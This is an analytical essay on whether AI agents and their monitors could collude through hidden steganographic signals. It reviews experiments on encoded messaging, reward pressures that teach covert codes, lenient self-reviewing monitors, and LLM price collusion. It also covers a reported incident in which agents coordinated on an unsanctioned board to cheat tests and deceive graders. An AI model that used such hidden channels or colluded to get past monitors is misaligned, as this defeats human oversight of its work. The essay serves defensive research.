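*R* = reward for success − penalty for visible content

Suppose a company trains an agent together with a reviewing model. The reviewer has to choose between two actions, and only the agent knows which is right. Both models earn 1 point when the reviewer chooses correctly. The company also deducts 0.8 points for any note that mentions shortcuts, because customers dislike such notes. But to choose correctly, the reviewer needs to know whether the agent took a shortcut.

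| The agent's note | Reviewer is right | Penalty | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the fact openly | 100% | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Reveals nothing | 50% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Varies slightly with the fact, by accident | 55% | 0 | 0.55 |
| Varies reliably with the fact, and the reviewer has adapted | 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

Training first removes the open statement, because leaving it out earns more reward. It then favours any accidental difference in wording that the reviewer already tends to read correctly. As that difference becomes more consistent, the reviewer gets more reward for responding to it and the agent for producing it.

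The agent gains from disguising the fact only if both terms are present. The employee added the penalty just to make the notes tidier, but without it the agent would get the full point for stating the fact openly. The reward for success is also necessary, because otherwise the agent could avoid the penalty by leaving the fact out.

The kind of penalty may also affect whether a model learns steganography. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) suggests that penalising particular topics might lead a model to develop a strange new vocabulary for them, while penalising everything that looks suspicious or incomprehensible might push it towards steganography.

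The same two-part reward can affect a single model's chain of thought, the working it writes before its answer. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 3 billion parameters trained to track a coin through a series of flips. The researchers rewarded correct answers and penalised the words the model would normally use for the two sides. In a successful run, the model used arbitrary symbols instead and was right 98 per cent of the time. When the researchers forced its working to begin with a fixed symbol, accuracy fell to about 55 per cent, close to guessing, so the model was using the symbols to keep track of the coin. In another task, a model trained to avoid certain characters' names also disguised names that had never been penalised.

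Skaf and colleagues call this steganography, but it is encoded reasoning in the sense used here, because the only check was a list of forbidden words.

The model also had trouble finding a code. Only one of three coin runs succeeded, even though the researchers had adjusted the training to encourage exploration. The model learned faster when they suggested a code or inserted successful examples. In a similar task, Anwar and colleagues had to add a bonus to get a model to use more than one code word for each side of the coin.

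Reinforcement learning can strengthen a behaviour only after the model has produced it by chance. If one attempt in 1,000 uses a workable code, 2,560 attempts have a 92 per cent chance of including at least one that does. If the rate is one in a million, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. Two runs with the same reward can therefore end differently, which makes the outcome hard to predict from the reward alone.

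### Early demonstrations with hidden messages

*Hidden in Plain Text* (Mathew, Matthews et al., 2025) studied this process in messages between models. It tested two ways to produce steganography, one using reinforcement learning to change the models' weights and the other using learning within the prompt. The paper reports the first demonstration that a badly specified reward can lead language models into unintended steganographic collusion. Neither checking the messages nor paraphrasing them fully prevented it.

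Mathew and colleagues' result is the most direct evidence that ordinary-looking incentives could teach an agent and a monitor to signal to each other. But because they set out to find methods that would reliably produce steganography, their result shows only that such rewards exist, not how often a developer would create one by mistake.

In *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*, Karpov, Adeleke and colleagues fine-tuned models with reinforcement learning and had them develop covert codes, use steganography when prompted, and respond to realistic scenarios that gave them a reason to hide their reasoning but no instruction to do so. Models with and without this training had only rudimentary abilities, measured by how much they could hide and how securely. Explicit guidance on the method markedly improved their performance.

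The two studies are consistent if the reward provides the incentive and the main obstacle is finding a good method. They do not show how quickly the skill develops, or whether a model that learns to hide a message will also learn to hide its reasoning.

### Messaging is much easier to learn than reasoning

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared hidden messaging, encoded reasoning and steganographic reasoning. In the messaging and steganographic reasoning tasks, a model answered an ordinary question while recording a series of values in its answer. For messaging, the prompt supplied the values. For steganographic reasoning, the model had to calculate them, for example by keeping a running total or following a ball through a shell game. For encoded reasoning, it did the calculation in conspicuous code words with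 no ordinary answer around them. The researchers switched off the model's private reasoning. They used GPT-5-mini as a detector to rate how much of the text seemed out of place, from 1 to 10, and counted scores up to 3 as covert.

In the first experiment, eight leading models received only a prompt that described a code and gave worked examples. Several could send a hidden message accurately and covertly. Gemini 3.5 Flash, for instance, had to place one of five possible values at each of ten positions. It placed 87 per cent of the values correctly, with an average suspicion score of 1.2. If the values were independent and the errors random, each text could convey about 15 bits.

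With the same general-purpose codes, essentially no model managed steganographic reasoning. In covert answers, the first few steps were typically correct, but accuracy on the rest was at chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first steps silently and then wrote them down, which would be hidden messaging rather than reasoning. Extra examples did not help GPT-5.5 reason this way, although it could send hidden messages from the description alone.

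They next used reinforcement learning on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters. The main part of the reward was *a* × *d*, where *a* is the share of values encoded correctly and *d* is a discount for suspicion:

*d* = 1 − (1 − *c*)(*s* − 1)/9

Here *s* is the detector's score and *c* is the share of the reward that remains at the highest score. With *c* = 0.1, a perfectly encoded answer earned the full reward if it looked natural and a tenth of the reward if it looked blatantly odd.

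The model had to hide five yes-or-no values in each answer. It learned encoded reasoning almost immediately, and it could hide messages almost perfectly within about 100 training steps, or about 6,400 attempts at 64 texts per step. On steganographic reasoning, it had reached only 69 per cent after 760 steps, or nearly 49,000 attempts, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Its answers looked entirely natural by then, but only the early values were reliable.

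Schulz and colleagues also let the model invent its own code. With ten values to hide, messaging reached 99 per cent within 140 steps, while steganographic reasoning stayed between 54 and 59 per cent from step 100 to the last test at step 280. The model can therefore learn to design a usable code as well as follow one. The researchers gave the sender's description of the code to the receiver, a fresh copy of the same model, so the sender did not have to teach the code itself.

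The detector was also fairly lenient. In the runs with a supplied code, the researchers instructed it only to judge whether all the text served the task. When they tested it on answers that a program had encoded with the formatting code from those runs, 91 per cent counted as covert. The share fell to 64 per cent on longer answers, with a more varied code and instructions that mentioned hidden information. Near-perfect messaging in this experiment therefore means near-perfect accuracy and a low score from a detector that had not been told to look for hidden information.

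### Training on correct examples

A model might fail under reinforcement learning because it never finds the right behaviour, even if it is capable of it. Schulz and colleagues therefore turned to supervised training, in which the model learns from texts that already contain correctly encoded values. They measured how many training steps each model needed to encode 95 per cent of values correctly.

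| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not by 1,400 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not by 10,000 | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not by 21,000 | 1,900 | Not by 19,000 |
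| Inkling | 1,000 | Not by 2,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

Steganographic reasoning succeeded in six of the eleven combinations of model and task and took 2.4 to 20 times as many steps as messaging. Encoded reasoning took no more than 200 steps in any of them.

Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model has to read its previous hidden value, calculate the next one, encode it and continue the ordinary answer, all in a single round of computation. Messaging and encoded reasoning each require only some of these steps. The researchers did not test this explanation directly, but it fits their finding that models learned both easier skills and still struggled to combine them.

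### A task that made hiding easy

Steganographic reasoning was much easier when the ordinary task was a packing problem. The model had to try several ways of filling a bag with items of different weights and values, then report the best. Since it was supposed to try arbitrary combinations, it could pick ones that recorded its hidden calculation without making the answer worse.

With prompting alone, GPT-5.5 recorded all 24 steps of a hidden calculation and reached the right final answer 92 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent when it had to answer immediately. None of the other eight models carried the calculation through to the end. Under reinforcement learning that scored every hidden value, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B went from guessing to 100 per cent accuracy in about 20 training steps.

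Schulz and colleagues then stopped rewarding the hidden values and rewarded only a correct final answer, still reducing the reward for suspicion. This is closer to ordinary training, which usually rewards results. The 35-billion-parameter model stayed at chance for all 40 steps. Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 397 billion parameters, reached 100 per cent by step 30, after about 1,900 attempts, and also learned to record every intermediate value correctly.

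The larger model's answers were not well hidden. Their average suspicion score was 5.2, above the researchers' limit of 3, though it fell to around 4 by the end. The penalty was milder in the packing task, with *c* = 0.5, so an answer scoring 5.2 still kept about 77 per cent of its reward. Longer training might have made the model more covert, but the run stopped ten steps after the model mastered the calculation.

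The model also did not invent the code, because its prompt described one. The run shows that rewarding the outcome can teach a large model to use a hidden channel it already knows about, though this channel was unusually convenient.

An agent that writes software may have similar channels. Schulz and colleagues mention variable names as an example of the arbitrary choices that fill realistic agent transcripts. If that is right, it may be easier to hide messages in the software company's patches than in the accompanying notes.

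### How much can a model learn to hide?

Most of these experiments hid a few values in a text. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) describes MEC-LLM, a system that hides far more. MEC-LLM adds a few trainable layers to a language model whose existing weights stay fixed, and the whole system is trained to approach the theoretical limit for undetectable messages.

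The training objective is minimum-entropy coupling. A coupling is a way of linking two random quantities, here the secret *X* and the next token *Y*, while keeping each one's own probabilities unchanged. The information that one gives about the other is

I(*X*; *Y*) = H(*X*) + H(*Y*) − H(*X*, *Y*)

The first two terms are fixed, so the token carries the most information when the joint entropy H(*X*, *Y*) is smallest. Suppose the secret is one random bit, and the model would normally choose "big" three times in four and "large" otherwise. When the bit is 0, the sender always writes "big". When it is 1, the sender picks either word with equal probability. Over many texts, "big" still appears 75 per cent of the time, but each choice conveys about 0.31 bits of information about the secret on average.

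MEC-LLM hid random 128-bit secrets at about 1.8 bits per token, so each secret took roughly 71 tokens. This rate is lower than those Yan and Murawaki achieved with Llama-2-7b and smaller models, but they used a separate program to control the choice of tokens, whereas MEC-LLM does this with trained layers of the model itself.

A classifier given only the text could barely distinguish MEC-LLM's output from ordinary text. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen hidden-message text above a randomly chosen ordinary one, was 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. A classifier also given the model's output probabilities separated the two perfectly, with an AUC of 1.00. An overseer with access to those probabilities might therefore detect hidden messages that a reader would miss. The software company could collect the probabilities if it ran the model itself, but an outside supplier might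 not provide them.

The channel was fragile. The receiver got 12.8 per cent of the bits wrong in the original texts and 48.7 per cent wrong after Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased them under 13 different instructions. Random guessing would get 50 per cent wrong. If the sender used all 128 positions to repeat one yes-or-no answer and the errors were independent, a majority vote would almost always recover the answer from the original text, but only about 60 per cent of the time after paraphrasing.

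MEC-LLM shows that a trained model can carry out a kind of steganography that once seemed to require a separate program. But it was trained to do this from the start, so it is not evidence that the skill would emerge by accident.

### Would ordinary training teach an agent and a monitor to signal?

Signalling a deliberate flaw requires only hidden messaging, so the slow progress on steganographic reasoning offers little protection. The Qwen model that learned hidden messaging in about 100 steps is much smaller than the leading models, so training can produce the skill even in a model that isn't exceptional.

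Ordinary training rewards results and doesn't score each value in a hidden message, but this is less of an obstacle when the message is very short. In the packing task, a single reward had to guide nine hidden steps. If the monitor's decision depends on a one-bit message, the decision shows whether the bit got through. Schulz and colleagues did not train messaging using only outcome rewards, so their results don't show how quickly models would learn it that way.

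Ordinary training would probably teach steganography less effectively than the messaging runs by Schulz and colleagues, because those runs rewarded the encoding directly and gave the receiver the code. They also left out a common penalty for drifting from the model's earlier way of writing. Schulz notes that this penalty might limit the growth of strange language, but could also make steganography more likely, because a change of meaning hidden within conventional wording would escape it.

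A company may never train the agent and the monitor together. If the monitor's weights stay fixed while the agent is trained to earn low suspicion scores, the agent may find wording that the monitor scores as less suspicious than it should. The monitor doesn't learn that the wording means "this flaw is deliberate", so the agent is exploiting a weakness in the monitor rather than colluding with it. Schulz similarly recommends including models with fixed weights in the process because they can't learn a new code through training. This protection is incomplete if the monitor keeps a record of past work, since models can also learn a code from their prompts.

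Developers can create some of the same pressure without training on a detector's scores. Suppose that, of 100 candidate agents, 80 behave well, 15 misbehave openly and 5 misbehave in a way the detector misses. If the company discards the 15 it catches, the hidden cases rise only from 5 to about 6 per cent of the agents, but they now make up all of the misbehaviour. Schulz calls this a selection effect. It can preserve a hidden behaviour that already exists, though each round of selection shapes behaviour much less than training on thousands of scored attempts does.

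OpenAI accidentally tested part of this mechanism. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that the company scored models' chains of thought during some reinforcement-learning runs, against its own policy. OpenAI found no clear loss in how well people could monitor the models' reasoning, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. It still expects enough pressure of this kind to do damage. OpenAI shared an early draft with Redwood Research, a safety organisation, and revised it to address the reviewers' most important criticisms, according to Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

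This is some evidence that limited accidental pressure need not produce an obvious problem. It is weak evidence about collusion, because the analysis concerned the readability of one model's reasoning and did not test whether a second model had learned to respond to a signal.

### What a forecast can rest on

The best-supported basis for a forecast is the order in which models learn these skills. In every comparison by Schulz and colleagues, models either learned steganographic messaging before steganographic reasoning or learned only messaging. If a company waits for its models to pass a test of steganographic reasoning, they will probably have learned steganographic messaging already.

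The experiments don't show when models might develop this skill. A hundred training steps may take hours, but a developer might not run those steps with a suitable reward for years, or ever. Schulz points out that enough reinforcement learning is known to let models evade detectors, so the open problem is to compare the pressure in such experiments with the pressure in real training. Nobody has a rigorous way to make that comparison.

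The effect of model size is also uncertain. The two Qwen models performed very differently in the packing task, which suggests that size matters, but each was run only once, and they differ in generation as well as size. Inkling, the largest model in the supervised comparison at 975 billion parameters, showed no progress on steganographic reasoning. However, Schulz and colleagues stopped it at twice the number of steps it had needed for messaging, while Inkling-Small had needed 2.7 times as many steps for reasoning as for messaging. Inkling's failure is therefore also weak evidence about the effect of size. *NEST* found improvement across Claude generations, but this adds only a few data points, from models that differ in many ways besides size.

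One early sign of progress now looks less convincing. Zolkowski and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5 solved slightly more problems when told to hide its working with certain codes. GPT-4.5 was no longer available when Schulz and colleagues tried to reproduce this, so they used seven models of similar ability, two of which improved. Much of the gain came because the instructions for the code also explained the problem more fully. A smaller gain remained after the researchers corrected for this, but the supposed hidden working in those answers was no more accurate than chance, so the higher scores don't show that the models were using steganography.

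Progress may also be sudden. During supervised training on the running total, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B got no whole sequence right until step 4,300, and its success rate stayed below 10 per cent until about step 9,500. It then passed 90 per cent within roughly 900 steps. The share of individual values it got right had been rising for much of that time, but a company that recorded only complete successes would have had little warning.

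Tests on leading models may miss the skill. Schulz and colleagues applied reinforcement learning and supervised training only to open models, and tested the leading commercial ones with prompts, the weakest of their three methods. Schulz also warns that a model might deliberately underperform in a test. The developers of the largest models could learn more by applying both kinds of training to them, as he and his colleagues urge.

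For the software company, how it trains its models is more useful to watch than how large they are. The risk is greatest if the agent and the monitor share a reward, the agent loses points for openly saying what the monitor needs to know, and both continue to learn. With those incentives, a smaller model might develop in an afternoon a signal that a larger model trained without them might never develop.

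## Can a monitor favour an agent without any hidden signal?

A developer could avoid every reward that encourages secret signals and still end up with a monitor that passes bad work. Premise 1 of the inability argument is that the monitor needs information from the agent to pass the agent's deliberate flaws while scoring everything else honestly. If the monitor can favour the agent without that information, or can get it from an undisguised source, models being bad at steganography offers little protection.

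### Monitors that go easy on their own work

Developers sometimes ask a model to change some code and then, in the same conversation, ask it whether the change is good. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects the verdict. In the baseline format, the user presented the work in a fresh conversation. In the other two formats, the work appeared as the model's own output, and the model rated it either in the same reply or after a follow-up question. The researchers tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, none newer than 2025.

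In one experiment, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how correct they were. The researchers then ran each project's own tests to see which patches worked. When GPT-5 rated its patches in fresh conversations, it scored a working patch above a failing one 99 per cent of the time. That fell to 92 per cent when it rated them in answer to a follow-up question, and to 89 per cent when it wrote the patch and the rating in the same reply. Ratings of failing patches rose the most when the format changed.

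The effect on safety judgements could be larger. In another test, planted comments led models to write insecure code. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared as its own work. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

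Telling a model that it had written a patch typically moved its rating by less than half a point. The bias arose when the layout of the conversation implied that the model had written the patch, and it was usually strongest when the model had in fact just written it. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in the same formats, it still ranked them correctly 99 per cent of the time. Letting models reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

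Developers can easily miss this problem because they often test monitors on a fixed set of examples that the monitor did not write. In one such test, seven of the ten models rated essays more harshly on average when the essays were presented as their own. The same models could still be lenient with their own work once deployed.

Moving the work into a fresh conversation largely avoids the bias, and the software company already does this if its monitor reads each patch separately. A related tendency, self-preference, may remain. Panickssery and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text and linked this ability to a preference for it. Wataoka and colleagues (2024) traced the preference to familiarity, because models score text higher when they find it predictable. Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2025) found that models also favour the output of related models. A monitor from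 the agent's own family might therefore overrate its patches even in a fresh conversation. But a model can also be right to prefer its own output, because a stronger model may have written the better answer.

Like collusion, self-attribution bias gives the overseer a low suspicion score for bad work. Researchers have worried that a scheming monitor would pass work it recognised as coming from a copy of itself, unless it suspected a test. The monitors in this study behaved similarly without any sign of a plan. There was no request from the agent or expected reward for the monitor, so the two were not cooperating. Khullar and colleagues conclude that ruling out scheming does not rule out such failures, and that finding one does not prove scheming.

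### How planted flaws expose a lenient monitor

General leniency is hard to sustain because it affects far more patches than the agent needs. In the earlier example, the software company's monitor could find 20 accidental flaws and one deliberate flaw in every 1,000 patches. If it is lenient with everything, it will pass all 21. Over 10,000 patches, the engineers' 5 per cent sample will then include about ten bad patches. If the monitor passes only the deliberate flaws, the sample will include an average of 0.5 bad patches.

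The engineers can get an answer sooner by planting flaws of their own. If an honest monitor misses 10 per cent of planted flaws and a lenient one misses half, then out of 40 flaws the honest monitor will miss about 4 and the lenient one about 20. The chance that an honest monitor would miss 20 or more is below one in a billion.

But the planted work has to be the kind the monitor favours. If the monitor is lenient only with the agent's writing, it may correctly flag every flaw the engineers wrote themselves. They would need flawed patches written by a copy of the agent and presented exactly as in normal use. When a model reviews its own work in the same conversation, it has to write the flawed patch there too.

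### Prices that rise without communication

Economists have studied tacit collusion, in which competing sellers keep prices high without communicating or making an agreement, because each expects that undercutting the other would start a price war. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model run competing sellers. In each period, each model set a price after seeing its own sales and profits and the prices both had charged. The models were instructed to maximise profit over time and could not message each other.

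In this market, the competitive price is about $1.47, and a single owner of both sellers would charge about $1.92. Over ten runs, prices settled at an average of $1.80, or 22 per cent above the competitive price, when the models' objective included future profits. Prices settled at about $1.47 when the models were told to consider only the current period.

Repetition makes the high price stable. Let *C* be a seller's profit per period when both keep prices high, *D* its profit in a period when it undercuts the other, and *N* its profit when both compete. Suppose that the rival notices undercutting with probability *ρ* and then competes for good. The high price lasts only if each seller values next period's profit, relative to this period's, by at least

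δ = (*D* − *C*) / [*D* − *C* + *ρ*(*C* − *N*)]

If *D* is 8, *C* is 5 and *N* is 3, a seller whose rival always notices undercutting will keep cooperating only if it values next period's profit at 60 per cent or more of this period's. If the rival notices only one time in ten, the threshold rises to 94 per cent. Cooperation therefore depends on each side being able to see what the other did.

Keppo and colleagues then made the sellers different from each other and repeated part of the experiment with GPT-5-mini. The table shows how far the average price rose above the competitive level.

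| Pair of sellers | DeepSeek | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Both value future profits | 22% | 57% |
| One cares only about the current period | 10% | 36% |
| One cannot see the other's past prices | 7% | 42% |
| One has 32 billion parameters, the other 14 billion | 21% | Not tested |

Differences in goals and information weakened collusion, though much less with GPT-5-mini. A difference in model size hardly weakened it. The larger model tended to set a price that the smaller one learned to follow, although the pair took more than twice as long to settle.

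Adding sellers eventually helped too. Five DeepSeek models never settled on a common price within 1,000 periods. Four charged an average of $1.63. Keppo and colleagues report this as 11 per cent above the competitive level, but they used the benchmark for two sellers. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, calculates a competitive price of $1.33 for four sellers in the same market, which puts the average price about 23 per cent above the competitive level.

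Lee also tested whether models from different developers collude less. Each market had four sellers, each run by an inexpensive model from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI or DeepSeek. Sellers in all-Claude markets captured 79 per cent of the extra profit that perfect collusion would bring, against 72 per cent for Gemini and 24 per cent for DeepSeek. Those in all-GPT markets captured none, but mainly because their prices drifted too high to be profitable. Mixed markets averaged 31 per cent and single-model markets 40 per cent, a difference that chance could easily explain. Two Claude and two Gemini sellers together captured 92 per cent. With one model from each developer, sellers captured only 2 per cent, but the difference from the single-model average was not statistically significant after correcting for the seven mixtures tested.

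Telling models not to collude has had mixed results. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, such an instruction lowered the prices of two patient GPT-5-mini sellers to $1.04, close to their costs. But *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 agents still tended to collude despite instructions not to.

### Why scoring is harder than pricing

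A seller's high price benefits its rival and shows that the seller is cooperating. The sellers have no private facts to convey, and each can punish the other by cutting its price. The agent and the monitor lack most of these advantages. When a flawed patch passes, the agent can't tell whether the monitor let it through on purpose or missed the flaw. The monitor may never learn whether the flaw was deliberate, and it may gain nothing from passing the patch, whereas both sellers profit from high prices.

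Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, provide further evidence that it matters whether agents can see each other's moves. Pairs of agents that set prices every period using a full history, including the rival's prices, could keep prices high. Agents that updated their pricing only periodically, using summaries of their own profits, moved towards competitive prices. The two groups also differed in how often they updated their pricing, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of visibility.

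The overseer can also check scores better than prices, because a low suspicion score for a patch with a known flaw is wrong, while a price of $1.80 is not wrong in itself. And if the company rewards its monitor separately for the accuracy of each score, the monitor has no reason to sacrifice reward now for a later favour, much like the seller that cares only about the current period.

Scoring comes closest to pricing when two agents review each other's work and see the scores they receive. Each can then return a generous score for a generous score without sending a message. In the simplest arrangement, both agents score everything generously, but planted flaws would reveal this. To favour only certain bad patches, each agent would still need a way to tell which ones the other wanted passed.

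### An open message board

Two AI systems don't need to disguise their messages if nobody reads or acts on them. In July 2026, agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was running its models through a cybersecurity test. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research's chief scientist investigated the break-in. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. All or nearly all of the participants were doing test tasks, and none was a monitor assigned to score the others.

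At first, agents mostly used the board to ask questions and request help. Later they used it mainly to share information and ideas, often about ways to cheat on the test. They also divided up the work and developed rules for settling conflicts. Some risked failing their own tasks to learn something useful to the others. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board.

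The messages were full of jargon and abbreviations, but they weren't disguised as ordinary text about something else. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents had been leaving one another notes since May. One read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" An internal team noticed some of this activity later that month. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an earlier version of the board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. Incident response leaders did not recognise the messages' significance at the time. OpenAI took the compromised system offline on 5 July, and agents created a new board on 8 July.

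The agents may have learned to look for one another during training. The research model behind most of the activity had trained while an earlier board was in use. OpenAI also says that it let models delegate work to other agents in some training and evaluation samples, although it meant to keep agents isolated in most settings. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can cooperate at scale without steganography, but weaker evidence that they would do so without relevant training.

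OpenAI had switched off its automatic review system for the test. When it later ran the system on a sample of the agents' records, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. This suggests that the agents went unchecked because no such monitor was running, not because one favoured them. But OpenAI does not say how many dangerous actions the system missed, and the system had no chance to communicate with the agents.

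Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to analyse much of the evidence. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose records it was reading, and they worried that its summaries were too charitable. They noticed no specific case of lying, though they could not rule it out. A monitor that reads an agent's own account of its actions may become lenient in the same way, without any hidden signal or intention to help.

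At the software company, the message board's equivalent might be a shared folder or an old ticket that both models can open. Premise 2 allows for an overseer who *may* read the agent's work, but premise 3 follows only if somebody is likely to read it. If nobody checked the folder, the agent could tell the monitor in plain English which patch to pass. The monitor would still have to be willing to comply, and the engineers would find clear evidence if they looked.

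### When the work itself is enough

A monitor can favour some work without a hidden signal if something it already sees distinguishes that work from the rest. The engineers can often see it too and use it to design a test.

| Work the monitor favours | What it needs to know | Planted work that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Nothing | Any flawed patch |
| Everything the agent writes | Who wrote the patch | A flawed patch by a copy of the agent |
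| Patches with a certain kind of flaw | What the flaw is | A patch with the same kind of flaw |
| Deliberate flaws that look accidental | Which flaws are deliberate | A flawed patch that carries the agent's signal |

A login page that accepts a secret password is much more likely to be deliberate than a miscounted loop. If only one accidental flaw in 100 looks as purposeful as the deliberate one, the flaw is as strong evidence as a mark that appears by accident in 1 per cent of notes. A monitor choosing among the 21 flawed patches can again be 83 per cent confident that it has found the deliberate one, this time without a signal. But an engineer who samples the patch can draw the same conclusion.

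A monitor may not need to know what an agent intended in order to favour it. If two models share credit for finishing a task, the one reviewing the work can see that a test result is fake and pass it because the team will benefit. In the experiments where models inflated the scores of other models facing shutdown, they could tell from the situation when leniency would help. Engineers could expose either behaviour by recreating the situation, provided the monitor did not recognise it as a test.

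Access to the agent's private reasoning could also give the monitor everything it needs to favour the agent. According to OpenAI, the models in the Hugging Face incident reasoned very explicitly about deceiving the automated graders. A colluding monitor could learn which patches to pass from the same kind of reasoning that an honest monitor could use to catch sabotage. The agent would not have to send a signal, but the plan would remain in a record that the engineers could read.

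An agent that wants its sabotage to survive an engineer's inspection has a reason to make the flaw look accidental. If it also keeps its intention out of every record the monitor can read, the monitor cannot tell that the flaw is deliberate, and premise 1 holds again. The agent then needs a signal, and the engineers cannot plant a copy of a signal they have not identified.

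## How do detection and rewriting change the answer?

The engineers can search the agent's notes for a hidden signal, test whether the monitor responds to one, or rewrite the notes so that the signal never reaches the monitor. How much steganographic skill the agent needs depends on which of these defences they use. If nobody reads the notes, the agent needs none. Some defences raise the skill required, which makes it more of a bottleneck. Others can catch the pair however well the agent hides its signal, which makes skill less of a bottleneck because it would no longer be enough.

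### Searching the text

In 1998, the cryptographer Christian Cachin defined secure steganography by comparing two probability distributions, *C* for ordinary texts and *S* for texts that carry hidden messages. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates his definition, a scheme is ε-secure against a passive warden if the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two is less than ε:

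KL(*C*, *S*) = Σ *C*(*x*) log [*C*(*x*)/*S*(*x*)] < ε

The sum runs over all possible texts *x*. The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A scheme with zero divergence is perfectly secure.

No detector, however intelligent, can catch a perfectly secure scheme from the text alone. *Provably Secure Disambiguating Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2024) describes the warden's task as deciding whether a text is ordinary or carries a hidden message. Under perfect security, any given text is as likely in one case as in the other, so reading it gives no evidence for either. A detector that flags 3 per cent of ordinary notes will therefore also flag 3 per cent of notes with hidden messages.

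When the divergence is small but not zero, it limits how well any detector can do. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, gives the limit as

AUC ≤ ½ + √(ε/2)

where an AUC of 0.5 again means guessing and the divergence uses natural logarithms.

Suppose the agent in the software company adds its mark to one note in 1,000. If the mark appears by accident in 1 per cent of ordinary notes, its overall frequency rises to about 1.1 per cent, a divergence of roughly 0.00005 per note. Divergences add up over independent notes, so the limit for a batch of 100 is about 0.55, barely better than guessing. For the mark that appears by accident in 0.01 per cent of notes, the divergence is about 16 times as large and the limit for 100 notes is 0.70. These figures assume that the mark is the only difference between the agent's notes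 and ordinary ones.

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) builds perfectly secure schemes for sources in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones. The number of hidden bits per symbol approaches the theoretical maximum. Perfectly secure schemes usually require a shared secret key, as does the model in *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography* (2009).

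Cachin's definition is harder to apply to language models than to a channel whose normal traffic is known. Anwar and colleagues point out that measuring the divergence requires a sample of text known to be innocent, and that collecting one means already knowing which texts hide something. The company has the same problem if the agent wrote all of its notes. Notes from another model would not solve it, because models also write differently from one another for innocent reasons.

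Searching the text therefore makes steganographic skill more of a bottleneck, but only to the extent that the search is thorough. Gemini's four-bit messages received lower suspicion scores than ordinary answers, so current models may already have enough skill to evade a model that only rates notes for oddness. If an agent's notes match the ordinary distribution, better readers are no more likely to detect the hidden messages.

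### Comparing two readers

A hidden message is useful only if somebody acts on it. Anwar and colleagues propose watching for this effect. They present the same message to a receiver that may know the code and to a "sentinel", a trusted model of similar ability that does not know it. Each reader's gain is the improvement in its performance on a chosen task when it can see the message:

gain = score with the message − score without it

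The steganographic gap is the receiver's gain minus the sentinel's. The normalised gap is the steganographic gap divided by the receiver's gain, and its maximum is 1.

Suppose the engineers ask which flaws in a set are deliberate. Without the agent's notes, the monitor and the sentinel are each correct 55 per cent of the time. With the notes, the monitor is correct 85 per cent of the time and the sentinel 60 per cent. The monitor gains 30 percentage points and the sentinel gains 5, so the gap is 25 points. The normalised gap is 25/30, or about 0.83, which means that roughly five-sixths of the monitor's gain from the notes is unavailable to the sentinel.

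A short message is easy to hide from a statistical search, but being short doesn't protect it from this test. If half the flaws are deliberate and one hidden bit identifies them perfectly, the monitor's accuracy rises from 50 to 100 per cent. If the sentinel's accuracy doesn't improve, the gap between their gains is 50 points. A long message irrelevant to the task would produce no gap. The test can also detect perfectly secure schemes, because it doesn't depend on the text looking unusual.

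### How the gap behaved in experiments

Anwar and colleagues tested the measure on artificial cases in which they controlled what each reader could decode. In the first, Qwen2.5-14B wrote out its reasoning on maths problems, general-knowledge questions and coin-tracking puzzles, and the researchers enciphered a growing share of the words before showing the reasoning to the sentinel. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 with plain text to 1 with every word enciphered. A smaller sentinel sometimes produced a negative gap, because it started from a lower baseline and gained more from the reasoning.

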